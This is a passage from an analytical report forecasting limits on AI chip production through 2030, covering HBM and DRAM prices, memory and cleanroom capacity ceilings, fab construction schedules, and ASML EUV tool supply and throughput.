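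Some work, such as a program that runs overnight, might tolerate slower answers. But Patel says customers have shown little interest in slow AI. He estimates that Anthropic could use its existing chips to offer Opus 4.6 at half the speed for a quarter to a fifth of the price, yet it doesn't. This reflects the tasks people were paying for in early 2026, and demand for a slower, cheaper service could grow if chips stay scarce and long unattended tasks become common. That demand would take years to affect memory supply, because designers would have to develop accelerators for the slower service. In the meantime, operators can save some HBM by moving cached data that isn't in use to ordinary server memory.

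### When ordinary DRAM pays better than HBM

A wafer of HBM holds fewer bits than a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so a maker earns more from it only if the higher price per bit more than makes up for the difference. Stacking and testing add costs that raise the required price further.

HBM used to pass this test easily. According to TechRadar, MS Hwang of Counterpoint says DRAM once sold for 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). KB Securities says Samsung agreed to a 150% price increase for 2027, which would put the 2026 price at very roughly $1.20 to $2.20, or five to nine times the old price of ordinary DRAM.

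But by the third quarter of 2026, the average price of all DRAM had reached $1.90. The table uses $2 for ordinary DRAM in both 2026 and 2027.

| | HBM price per gigabit | Ordinary DRAM | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | $1.20–2.20 | $0.25 | 5–9 | 3 |
| Late 2026 | $1.20–2.20 | $2 | 0.6–1.1 | 3–4 |
| 2027 contracts | $3–5.50 | $2 | 1.5–2.8 | about 4 |

(The first row uses the 2026 price of HBM, for lack of an earlier one.) On these numbers, makers would earn more in 2027 by moving wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM, even after the large increase in HBM prices. Consistent with this, Micron earned an 88% margin on consumer memory, slightly above its average, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

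Memory makers still have reasons to expand HBM. They have signed most of their 2027 contracts, and Micron expects HBM demand to grow faster than demand for ordinary DRAM until 2028, according to 鲍 in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*. A maker that moved its lines away from HBM now would risk losing Nvidia's business just as ordinary DRAM became cheap again. SK Hynix is expanding HBM4 production and expects the price gap to narrow in 2027.

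AI buyers can also afford to pay more. At $4 for HBM4 and $2 for server memory, the memory in a gigawatt of Rubin costs about $7.7 billion, including $4.4 billion for server memory. That is less than the $10–12 billion that Pandey and colleagues estimate the same gigawatt earns in rent each year. High DRAM prices are therefore more likely to divert memory from phones than to stop AI companies from buying it.

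### Shortage until 2030, or a glut in 2028

SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, expects the shortage to last through 2030, and SK Hynix repeated this forecast in its October results. It also said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. That claim includes volumes still under negotiation, since signed contracts cover only a little over half of the volumes for 2027 and 2028. Micron expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

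Several independent forecasts have the shortage easing much sooner. Chiang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* that Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, with a possible downturn in 2029. 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* reports that in TrendForce's base case, contract prices for ordinary DRAM level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In its pessimistic case, they start falling in the last quarter of 2027. TrendForce cites consumer brands that can't pay more, limits on power, and a possible cut in Nvidia's lending to smaller cloud companies. Chinese cloud companies had already reduced their orders for server DRAM, though American ones took most of the supply they gave up.

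*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), published by CSIS in September, lists future overcapacity among the risks of the HBM boom. Investors had the same worry in July, when a rally in memory shares stalled, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026).

Memory makers gain when customers expect a long shortage, because those customers sign long contracts and pay deposits. Shareholders gain too, as when SK Hynix's shares rose by almost 11% on the day it said it was sold out through 2029. Buyers gain from talk of a glut because it helps them negotiate lower prices or wait for them. Memory makers can also cite the risk of a glut to justify building slowly, as long as they don't alarm their investors.

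The slower rise in DRAM prices in late 2026 doesn't establish that the shortage is easing. According to IT之家, contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and TrendForce expected about 20% in the fourth. For ordinary DRAM alone, it expected 10 to 15%, as reported in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Nearly half of the DRAM sold is now under contracts with price caps, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, so prices would rise more slowly even if the shortage stayed just as bad.

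For a forecast of AI compute, the cause of a memory glut matters more than its date. If prices fall in 2028 because new fabs have opened, AI chipmakers can get more memory and build more chips. Prices could also fall because AI companies have cut their orders, in which case memory would no longer limit chip production, but production wouldn't rise. Either way, memory makers that lose money in 2028 or 2029 would probably delay new fabs, as they did after 2023, and supply would grow more slowly after 2030.

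### The memory ceiling from 2026 to 2030

The ceiling depends on total DRAM capacity, the share that AI buyers can get and the amount each gigawatt needs. It is easiest to measure all three in gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, counting each gigabyte of HBM as three to four:

$$G = \frac{E \times s}{m}$$

Here $E$ is the world's DRAM capacity, $s$ is AI's share and $m$ is the memory in one gigawatt of AI chips.

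For 2026, the bit figures from Chiam and colleagues give an $E$ of about 60 billion GB. Counterpoint's data support those figures: third-quarter revenue of nearly $200 billion at $1.90 per gigabit comes to about 105 billion gigabits, close to the SemiAnalysis average of 99 billion a quarter. The year's HBM would be enough for 27 gigawatts if every chip were a GB300, or 42 if every chip were a Rubin. A mix of the two gives just over 30, and some of the HBM made late in the year will go into chips that start running in 2027, so 30 gigawatts is a reasonable central value. At 0.65 billion GB per gigawatt, that uses about a third of the world's DRAM capacity.

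The bit figures are a better basis for this estimate than wafer counts, which give a higher number. A third of 2 million wafers a month would be 8 million a year, enough for 47 gigawatts at Patel's 170,000 wafers per gigawatt. But the 2 million is a theoretical maximum for the end of 2026 and includes older and less productive lines.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in DRAM wafers | 4.8% a year | 7% in 2027, then 14% a year | 7% in 2027, doubling by 2030 |
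| Growth in bits per wafer | 10% a year | 12% in 2027, then 10% a year | 12% in 2027, then 10% a year |
| AI's share of capacity in 2030 | one third | 55% | 55% |
| Memory per gigawatt from 2029, billion GB | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The low value for memory per gigawatt assumes twelve-die stacks in Rubin Ultra, the central value assumes eight-die stacks, and the high value assumes no increase from 2026. Bits per wafer here means ordinary DRAM, since $m$ already includes the wafer penalty. In the central and high cases, AI's share rises to 40% in 2027 and then by five points a year. Rounded to the nearest five, the results are:

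| Memory ceiling, GW of new AI chips a year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Central | 30 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| High | 40 | 45 | 70 | 100 | 150 |

Even with AI's share rising to 55%, the memory left for everyone else still grows by about 12% a year in the central case, because total capacity more than doubles. The low case combines several pessimistic assumptions, and buyers would probably respond to a flat ceiling by putting less memory on each chip.

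The amount of memory per chip matters about as much as the number of new fabs. The central value for 2030 falls from 90 gigawatts to 70 if Rubin Ultra and its successors use twelve-die stacks, and to about 70 if wafers and bits instead grow at the low case's rates. Nvidia has to choose the stack height before it ships Rubin Ultra in 2027, so forecasters can correct that assumption well before they know how many planned fabs will open on time.

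## Cleanroom space: why chipmakers have nowhere to put new tools in 2026 and 2027

TSMC and the memory makers can afford more chipmaking tools than they have room for. Patel calls cleanrooms the biggest bottleneck in building chip capacity in 2026 and 2027. Chiam and colleagues blame a lack of cleanroom space for the slow growth in N3 wafer and memory supply. In March 2026, they expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years.

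### What a cleanroom does

A grain of dust is hundreds of times as wide as the finest lines on an N3 chip, so a single grain can ruin a die. Fans above the ceiling push air through filters and down through holes in the floor, and the air carries particles away from the wafers. The system also holds temperature and humidity steady, because materials expand slightly as they warm, which would misalign the chip's layers.

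The floor has to be very still for the same reason. An EUV tool must place each layer within about 3 nanometres of the one below, so builders put the tools on a thick concrete slab that isolates them from pumps, fans and passing traffic.

Another level under the slab holds pumps, power supplies and pipes. Each tool needs its own connections for electricity, cooling water, vacuum and exhaust, and many also need ultrapure water, acids or toxic gases. An ordinary warehouse has none of this, so a chipmaker can't install tools in one while it waits for a fab.

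### From decision to full output

Published estimates of how long it takes to build a fab range from two to five years. Patel estimates two years, The Korea Herald roughly three, and Global Times' *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* three to five. The estimates probably differ mainly in whether they measure the time to a finished building, first wafers or full output.

聯合新聞網's *AI掀缺貨潮史上首見 記憶體廠砸6744億元台灣擴產* gives fab schedules for two smaller Taiwanese memory makers, Winbond and Nanya. Winbond plans to start building an extension in Kaohsiung in January 2027, install tools from January 2029 and reach volume production at the end of 2029. The table lists these schedules alongside those of larger fabs.

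| Stage | Time | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Months to several years | SK Hynix chose its Yongin site in 2019 and started building the first fab in 2025 |
| Shell and cleanroom | About 24 months | Yongin, February 2025 to February 2027; Winbond, January 2027 to January 2029 |
| Tool installation and qualification | 11–18 months | Winbond, 2029; TSMC's second Arizona fab, 2026 to the third quarter of 2027 |
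| Ramp to full output | 1–2 years or more | Nanya's new fab, first wafers in late 2027 and 80% of maximum in 2029 |

The shell is the concrete and steel structure. Crews fit out the cleanroom with filters, pipes and wiring, and they can begin in one part of the building while others finish the rest. The largest tools then arrive in pieces. ASML takes each EUV tool apart, flies it to the customer on several planes and reassembles it, which Patel says takes many months. During qualification, engineers run test wafers until the tools work together and customers accept the chips. The fab then adds tools to produce more wafers and fixes defects so that more of the dies on each wafer work.

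A memory maker that decided to build in December 2025 and already had a site with permits would have a cleanroom in early 2028, sell its first wafers around the start of 2029 and reach full output in 2030 or later. A company with a half-finished building could be about a year faster, with first output in late 2027 or early 2028. Nearly all the capacity that opens in 2027 therefore comes from existing buildings or from projects already under way before the shortage became obvious.

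TSMC's newest N3 plans fit this pattern. The Tainan fab it announced in October 2026 should start volume production within 20 months of the announcement. Wei estimates that construction alone takes longer than that, so TSMC probably started the building earlier or first intended it for another process. If the building was meant for 2-nanometre (N2) production, TSMC will later make fewer N2 wafers, which will offset some of the gain in N3 wafers.

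### Why TSMC had so little space ready

TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) reports that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches a target. TSMC then spends its money on the next process. N3 had been in production since 2023, so TSMC was preparing its new fabs for N2 when all the AI designers moved to N3.

TSMC had also kept total spending flat. It invested about $30 billion in each of two years and then $40 billion in 2025, according to figures given by Patel's interviewer. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC did not exceed its earlier spending peak until 2025, although the AI boom had begun in late 2022. The 2026 budget of $60–64 billion is about 50% higher than in 2025, but much of it is for fabs that open in 2028 or later.

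Analysts expect TSMC's spending to keep rising. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports an average forecast of $75 billion for 2027, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. TSMC has said only that its spending from 2026 to 2028 will be much higher than in the previous three years.

The 2026 budget can be turned into a rough number of wafers. Nanya's new fab will cost about $16 billion and make at most 45,000 wafers a month, or $356,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. Leading-edge logic needs more layers and more EUV, so suppose it costs one and a half times as much. TSMC said that 70 to 80% of its budget goes to advanced processes, or about $46 billion, which would then buy

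$$\frac{46 \times 10^9}{1.5 \times 356{,}000} \approx 86{,}000 \text{ wafers a month}$$

That is about a million wafers a year, enough for roughly 20 gigawatts of AI chips if all of them went to AI. This is a rough estimate of how much capacity each year of spending at this level can add, because the factor of one and a half is a guess and some of the money maintains existing fabs.

### Which fabs open when

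The table lists the main logic and DRAM projects with published dates. TSMC doesn't disclose the capacity of individual fabs.

| Fab | Makes | Planned start | Wafers a month | Change in schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | N2 | Since late 2025, in stages | Yearly N2 capacity to more than double in 2027 | – |
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | DRAM for HBM | Expanding in 2026 | – | – |
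| Samsung, Pyeongtaek | DRAM for HBM4 | By early 2027 | Up to 120,000 | – |
| TSMC, Tainan | N3 | First half of 2027 | – | On schedule |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 | – | Slipped from 2026, then moved forward slightly |
| Micron, Tongluo | DRAM | Second half of 2027 | – | – |
| Nanya 5A | DRAM | Second half of 2027 | 30,000 in 2028, 45,000 at most | – |
| SK Hynix, Yongin | DRAM | Cleanroom by February 2027, volume probably in 2028 | – | Moved forward |
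| Micron, Taoyuan | DRAM | Late 2027 or early 2028 | – | – |
| TSMC, another Tainan fab | N3 | First half of 2028 | – | New in October 2026 |
| TSMC, second Japanese fab | N3 | 2028 | – | Unchanged since April |
| TSMC, third Arizona fab | N2 | 2028 at the earliest | – | Moved forward |
| Winbond, Kaohsiung extension | DRAM | End of 2029 | – | – |

Micron is also building in Idaho and New York, mostly for late 2028 or later.

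Most of the recent changes moved dates earlier, but they don't prove that fabs will open on time. The second Arizona fab is a counterexample, since TSMC said in 2022 that it would open in 2026. The third Arizona fab could contribute from 2028, according to 周, about three years after construction began. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that TSMC broke ground on a fourth fab there in March 2026 and on a fifth later in the year. At the third fab's pace, neither would produce much before 2029.

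TSMC says it has nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide. It plans 13 in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad. These totals include packaging plants, so they can't be converted directly into wafer capacity.

SK Hynix has brought its plans forward the most. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*, reports that the company will spend 1,100 trillion won, about $710 billion, at three Korean sites over the coming decades, but warned that faster construction wouldn't meet the demand it expects for AI memory. Han (2026), in *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*, reports that the first Yongin fab will have three stacked production floors. Stacking fits more cleanroom onto the same land, but the company still has to build and equip every floor.

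Samsung's actual increase will probably be smaller than its figure suggests. An extra 120,000 wafers a month would be 18% of the roughly 660,000 it makes, yet one broker expects its DRAM wafer output to grow by only 1.3% in 2027. Samsung may fill the new lines slowly, or lose wafers elsewhere as it converts older lines. It has also restarted work on a much larger fab nearby, but that fab is still years from production.

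### How full the existing buildings are

Chipmakers are still finding room for many new tools, so the claim that they have nowhere to put them is too strong if taken literally. SEMI expects spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs to rise 31% in 2026, to $149 billion, according to SMM's *global 300mm fab equipment spending to reach 227 billion USD by 2029*. Higher prices may account for part of the increase. SEMI's figure also covers all kinds of chips, so some of the equipment is going to fabs that can't make AI hardware.

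TSMC's accounts suggest that its existing buildings had some room left too. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, total revenue rose from about $36 billion to $46.7 billion, and N3's share of wafer revenue grew. N3 revenue therefore rose by around 70% in half a year, before any of the new N3 fabs had opened. Most of that increase probably came from extra wafers. Revenue from the 5-nanometre family hardly changed, so TSMC doesn't seem to have given up much 5-nanometre output to make more N3.

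Demand still grew faster. At the Arizona ceremony, Wei joked to customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you", and Lisa Su, AMD's head, asked him for more from the same stage. The exchange shows that wafers were short, but not why. TSMC has also described its tool supply as tight. In October, its chief financial officer said the company had worked with toolmakers well in advance to prepare for its expansion.

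If cleanrooms are scarcer than tools, chipmakers will ask toolmakers to deliver later because their buildings aren't ready, whereas a tool shortage would leave finished cleanrooms partly empty. Patel thinks cleanrooms are scarcer in 2026. He says that Applied Materials and Lam Research, two large makers of tools for other production steps, are expanding a lot but that their customers have no place for the extra tools.

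Samsung's contract chipmaking business struggled for years to fill its factories. *Samsung's own memory unit pushes its foundry toward a 2027 capacity crunch* (Chen, 2026) reports that Samsung now expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 for every process below 8 nanometres. AI chip designers who can't get N3 wafers from TSMC will therefore find little room at Samsung either.

### Buying an old plant

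A company can avoid building a shell by buying an existing one. In March 2026, Micron paid $1.8 billion for a plant in Tongluo, Taiwan, where the contract manufacturer Powerchip had made older types of chips. Micron expects output in the second half of 2027, 15 to 21 months after the purchase. A new fab would have taken about three years to start production, so the purchase saved at least a year.

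Micron's earlier purchase in Tainan went more slowly. It bought a factory from AUO, a display maker, in August 2024 for NT$7.4 billion (about $230 million), but didn't install the first tools until September 2026. Micron also ordered more than NT$20 billion of engineering work for the site, nearly three times the purchase price. The company may not have been in a hurry in 2024, so two years isn't the minimum for such a conversion. But the size of the order suggests that the buyer of a factory built for another industry mostly gets land, a structure and utility connections.

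Few suitable plants are for sale, and buying one ends its previous production. Makers of older chips also have customers to supply, so buying plants will probably remain a small source of cleanroom space.

### Converting lines and moving production steps

Converting an existing line takes less time than building or buying. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper citing Korean media, reports that Samsung plans to raise output at its second flash memory plant in Xi'an from about 10,000 wafers a month to 50,000 within a year by converting part of its older lines and adding equipment in the existing workshops. Flash memory isn't DRAM, and the newspaper has an interest in presenting Chinese plants as the answer to the shortage, but the timescale is plausible.

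DRAM makers convert production lines to newer processes mainly to get more bits from each wafer. SK Hynix is moving older lines at its M16 fab in Icheon to 1c, its newest process. Engineers have to stop part of the line, replace tools and wait for yields to recover, so output can fall for some months before it rises. The newer process may also need more steps, and therefore more tools, per wafer. In that case, a fab with no room for more tools makes fewer wafers, with more bits on each.

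Patel says a company couldn't quickly turn a logic fab into a DRAM fab, or the reverse, because the two use such different mixes of tools. But TSMC can convert 5-nanometre tools to N3 because the two processes share much of their equipment. Blackwell uses 5-nanometre wafers, so more of those tools should become available as Nvidia replaces it with Rubin.

TSMC can also make part of an N3 wafer elsewhere. Most of the wafer's rounds of lithography don't use EUV, and some of these are similar to steps in older processes. TSMC can send wafers in sealed containers to a 5- or 7-nanometre fab for those steps and use the space it saves for more N3 tools. If it moves a share $f$ of the work out of the N3 fabs, and rebalances their tools, N3 capacity rises by a factor of

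$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Moving 10% of the work to older fabs would add about 11%. The gain ends when those fabs fill up, and every transfer adds time and a risk of contamination.

Together, these methods might add 10 to 25% to N3 output without a new building. They can't provide that gain every year, because each one uses up spare space or an older line.

### Terafab

Elon Musk wants to build a much larger fab called Terafab, a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX. Patel says the goal is a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab makes. If all were N3 wafers for AI, they would be enough for about 220 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year.

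Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two, but he rejects Musk's suggestion that it could be less clean than others. He is much more doubtful that Musk could quickly develop a manufacturing process, because that takes experience that even Intel and Samsung have struggled to match. Focus Taiwan reported in April that Wei had raised a similar objection, saying that contract chipmaking has no shortcuts.

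By October, TSMC was in talks with Terafab. Wei said they were discussing whether TSMC could use some of the project's capacity, and that any arrangement was possible as long as TSMC ran the fab. TSMC has separately sent a team to Texas to look for sites. If Musk supplied the building and TSMC brought a working process, the project would avoid the problem Patel considers hardest.

The talks are also modest evidence that TSMC values extra floor space, although Wei may partly want to keep Musk's companies as customers. A deal would not help before 2029. Even if builders finished a cleanroom by the end of 2027, which is close to Patel's faster estimate, installing and qualifying the tools would take most of 2028, and production would then have to ramp up. The ceiling below excludes Terafab because neither side has announced an agreement or an opening date.

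### The cleanroom ceiling from 2026 to 2030

The DRAM wafer growth used to calculate the memory ceiling already accounts for cleanroom space in memory fabs, so only logic fabs need a separate estimate. That estimate starts from TSMC's N3 production rate in late 2025, which was 1.6 million wafers a year.

| Wafers for AI a year, millions | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing N3 lines, with conversions | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
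| Four new N3 fabs | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| N2 and later processes | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Total | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The top row assumes that conversions and moved steps add 15%, and that AI gets 86% of N3 output in 2027 and 90% afterwards. Each new fab is assumed to make 25,000 wafers a month when full. The N2 row is the least certain. Patel says N2 has so far suited only phone chips, but Chiam and colleagues note that AMD will use it for part of its next accelerator. The totals grow by 0.8 million wafers in 2029 and 1 million in 2030, about what TSMC's 2026 budget would buy.

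In the central case, a gigawatt takes 55,000 wafers in 2027 and 50,000 from 2028, as yields improve. Blackwell chips add another 5 gigawatts in 2027. The 2026 values come from the earlier estimate of 20 to 30 gigawatts.

| Cleanroom ceiling for logic, GW of new AI chips a year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Central | 25 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 85 |
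| High | 30 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 105 |

The low case assumes that every new fab opens a year late, conversions add nothing and a gigawatt still needs 55,000 wafers. It also includes 5 gigawatts of Blackwell in 2028, because Nvidia would have good reason to keep making it. The high case assumes that existing lines produce a quarter more than in the central case and that a gigawatt needs 45,000 wafers. If most of TSMC's N3 revenue growth in 2026 came from extra wafers, the high value for 2027 is closer to the truth than the central one.

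Cleanroom space will probably stop being the main limit on new chip capacity during 2028. SEMI counts 13 new fabs or production lines opening in 2026 and 23 in 2027, and expects construction spending to rise from $47.5 billion in 2026 to $63.3 billion in 2027 and $68.4 billion in 2028. These totals include fabs for chips unrelated to AI. But most of the N3 fabs and several of the memory fabs open between early 2027 and late 2028, and they will all need tools at about the same time.

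The change could come earlier if toolmakers can't keep up, or later if construction slips. TSMC's second Arizona fab may be an early sign of it. The building was finished by January 2026, but volume production won't start until the third quarter of 2027. Advanced tools take longer to install than Winbond's, so the gap of at least 18 months doesn't prove that TSMC is waiting for deliveries. If more finished buildings take that long to start production in 2028, a tool shortage would be the most likely reason.

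## Chipmaking equipment: whether EUV machines become the limit by 2030

Patel expects ASML's EUV tools to become the scarcest input by 2028 or 2029, once the new fabs have room for them. In October 2026, ASML said the output it plans for 2027 and 2028 won't fully meet customer demand, according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026).

### How an EUV tool prints a layer

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools, which print the coarser layers. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so EUV machines operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, and the mask is also a mirror.

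An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at a stream of tiny droplets of molten tin. The laser fires about 50,000 times a second, according to Kearl in *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand*. Patel says it hits each droplet three times. The first two hits spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third is strong enough to make it give off EUV light.

Most of this light never reaches the wafer. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, counts six mirrors that each absorb roughly 40% of the light, so the share that gets through is only

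$$0.6^6 \approx 5\%$$

Patel counts about 18 mirrors per tool, probably because he includes the ones that gather and shape the light before it reaches the mask. Each part of the wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a dim source means a longer exposure. The main way to make a tool faster is to use a brighter source.

The mask and the wafer each sit on a moving platform called a stage. The two stages move in opposite directions while the light sweeps across one area of the wafer, then shift to the next area and repeat. Most moving parts must be accurate to less than 1 nanometre for the circuit's layers to line up within 3 nanometres.

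### Why production grows slowly

ASML assembles EUV machines in the Netherlands from four main modules. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, the mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. The German company Zeiss makes the most important optics. Patel says the supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies, counting the suppliers' suppliers.

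Each mirror has many extremely thin layers, and one uneven layer or a slight error in the mirror's curve can ruin it. Building 65 tools a year, with 18 mirrors each, takes about 1,200 mirrors, which is too few for mass production. Patel calls the work artisanal and guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss do it. They are so specialised that Zeiss can't quickly train many more.

The optics also determine which models ASML can build. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in July that the Zeiss optics for an older, slower model would run out around the end of 2026, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

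Weak demand has also held production down. ASML expected to ship about as many EUV tools in 2025 as in 2024, because the new tools were faster and gave customers the 30% more capacity they wanted (AllMind AI, *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). Output then rose from 44 tools in 2025 to about 65 in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). This increase of nearly half in one year shows that the supply chain can grow faster than its complexity suggests, although ASML may have started with some unused capacity.

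### The 200-gigawatt argument

Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV tools already in fabs. He expects ASML to add about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 a year by 2030. If deliveries rise steadily in between, they come to about 430 over the five years. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, this gives

$$\frac{275 + 430}{3.5} \approx 200 \text{ GW a year}$$

The result is a yearly figure for new chips, since each tool keeps printing wafers for about a decade. He acknowledges that it also assumes AI gets every EUV tool in the world, leaving none for phone or PC chips. If AI gets 30% of the capacity, the same tools support 60 gigawatts a year.

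The estimate is also slightly generous because it counts all 700 tools expected to be in place at the end of 2030. A tool delivered during that year needs months of reassembly and testing, so it adds little to the year's output. Only about 600 tools would be in place at the start of 2030, enough to support about 170 gigawatts, or about 50 gigawatts at a 30% share.

Patel uses the 200 gigawatts to argue that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could get the gigawatt a week he wants by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the total. But if AI companies together get only 30% of EUV capacity, OpenAI would need almost all of the chips made with that share.

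### Why Enverus forecasts 25 gigawatts

Enverus, which sells energy data and analysis, makes the much lower forecast of 25 gigawatts in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Haubert reports that Enverus puts AI's share of EUV passes at 20 to 25% in 2025 and about 30% in 2030. It expects most of the growth to come from new tools, because other industries have already committed to using the existing ones.

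The 30% share accounts for most of the difference from Patel's figure, but it still leaves a gap between 60 gigawatts and 25. At his assumed speed, 700 tools make about 413 million passes a year. If 30% of those passes produce only 25 gigawatts, each gigawatt takes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 413}{25} \approx 5 \text{ million passes}$$

compared with his 2 million. Enverus may expect fewer or slower tools. It may also define a gigawatt differently. If it counts only the power of the chips themselves, and not the rest of the rack, its 25 gigawatts would be about 35 as measured here, and the top of its range would be nearly 50.

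Current production suggests that the Enverus forecast is too low. The world is probably adding 20 to 30 gigawatts in 2026, as much as Enverus expects in 2030. At 2 million passes per gigawatt, 25 gigawatts take 50 million passes, about 31% of what 275 tools can make. AI may therefore have already reached the share Enverus forecasts for 2030. But the output and passes-per-gigawatt figures both come from SemiAnalysis, so this comparison isn't independent of Patel.

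### How many tools ASML will build

ASML has raised its plans twice since Patel gave his forecast in March 2026. In April, ASML (2026) said it could build at least 60 tools that year and, if demand supported it, at least 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) was planning 30% more capacity for 2027 than its 65 tools for 2026, and was investigating another 30% for 2028.

| EUV tools a year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
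|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March | 70 | 80 | – | just over 100 |
| ASML, April | at least 60 | at least 80 | – | – |
| ASML, July | about 65 | about 85 | about 110, under study | – |
| ASML, October | about 65 | about 85 | more than 110, under study | – |

(ASML's figures leave out its newest type, called High-NA. Patel doesn't say whether his include it.)

ASML could therefore pass 100 tools a year about two years earlier than Patel thought possible even with a very aggressive expansion. In July, it had nearly enough orders to fill its 2027 capacity. By October, it was receiving more orders for 2028, and customers were asking about 2029 and 2030, as Tom's Hardware reports.

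The 2026 target looks realistic. ASML sold 17 EUV tools in the third quarter, a rate of 68 a year. It expects revenue of €14.2–15.2 billion in the fourth quarter, up from €11.7 billion in the third, and €44–45 billion for the year.

Faster deliveries raise the total number of tools only gradually. If ASML delivers 110 tools in 2028 and increases annual deliveries by ten each year after that, about 785 will be in place at the end of 2030, 12% more than Patel's 700.

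### How fast the tools run

The assumed tool speed is a larger source of uncertainty. Patel uses 75 wafers an hour, but ASML rates its current model, the NXE:3800E, at 230. If tools ran at that speed, making a gigawatt of chips would take about 1.1 tools instead of 3.4, and 700 tools would support over 600 gigawatts a year.

A manufacturer rates a tool's speed under standard conditions, but chipmakers often need a higher dose of light, which slows the tool. The dose matters because light arrives as individual photons, and if too few hit a very small feature, random variation can spoil it. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, told Semiconductor Engineering that smaller features will need more photons per square centimetre. Many tools in service are also older and slower than the 3800E, and chipmakers use some to develop new processes.

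World wafer production gives a rough check on EUV tool throughput. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.2 to 3.5 million leading-edge logic wafers for 2025 implies up to 70 million EUV passes, at 20 per wafer. The world makes about 24 million DRAM wafers a year, and if half to all of them have five EUV layers, they add 60 to 120 million passes. The total is roughly 125 to 190 million passes, or 60 to 90 wafers an hour per tool if 275 tools run 90% of the time.

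Patel's figure of 75 is in the middle of that range. The check is partly circular, because the five passes per DRAM wafer come from his own total. But if the average tool could process 230 wafers an hour, most of the world's EUV capacity would be idle and chipmakers would have little reason to queue for more.

His decision to ignore future improvements is harder to justify. Dassen said that the 30% increase in tools for 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries, because more of them will be faster models. That makes the average new tool about 12% faster. About 20% of the 2026 deliveries are the older model, according to MarketBeat (2026), and almost none will be in 2027. ASML will start shipping the next model, the NXE:3800F, which is rated at 260 wafers an hour, in 2027 and reach full volume in 2028.

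Tools already in fabs are getting faster too. Every NXE:3800E can be upgraded to process 10 more wafers an hour. ASML (2026) explained in July that many upgrades are mainly software, so fabs don't have to stop the tool for long. In early 2026, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which it expects to allow 330 wafers an hour by 2031, too late to affect most of the tools that will make chips in 2030.

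### High-NA EUV

A High-NA (high numerical aperture) tool's optics collect light over a wider range of angles, so it can print finer features. According to ASML, chipmakers told a conference in early 2026 that it could replace three EUV masks with one on some layers and cut about 100 process steps to 10. This would free time on ordinary EUV tools and many other machines.

Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC doesn't plan to use High-NA tools in production until 2030 or 2031. Since TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators, High-NA will hardly affect their supply before then. High-NA tools also print only half the area of standard EUV tools at a time, so very large dies such as Rubin's would have to be printed in two parts.

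Memory makers may benefit sooner. Samsung plans to use High-NA tools for DRAM production in 2028. Intel already uses them for some of its PC processors and plans to use them in its next process, 14A, also in 2028. But ASML hasn't said how many it will ship, so it is hard to estimate how much EUV time the tools will save by 2030.

### Going back to 7-nanometre chips

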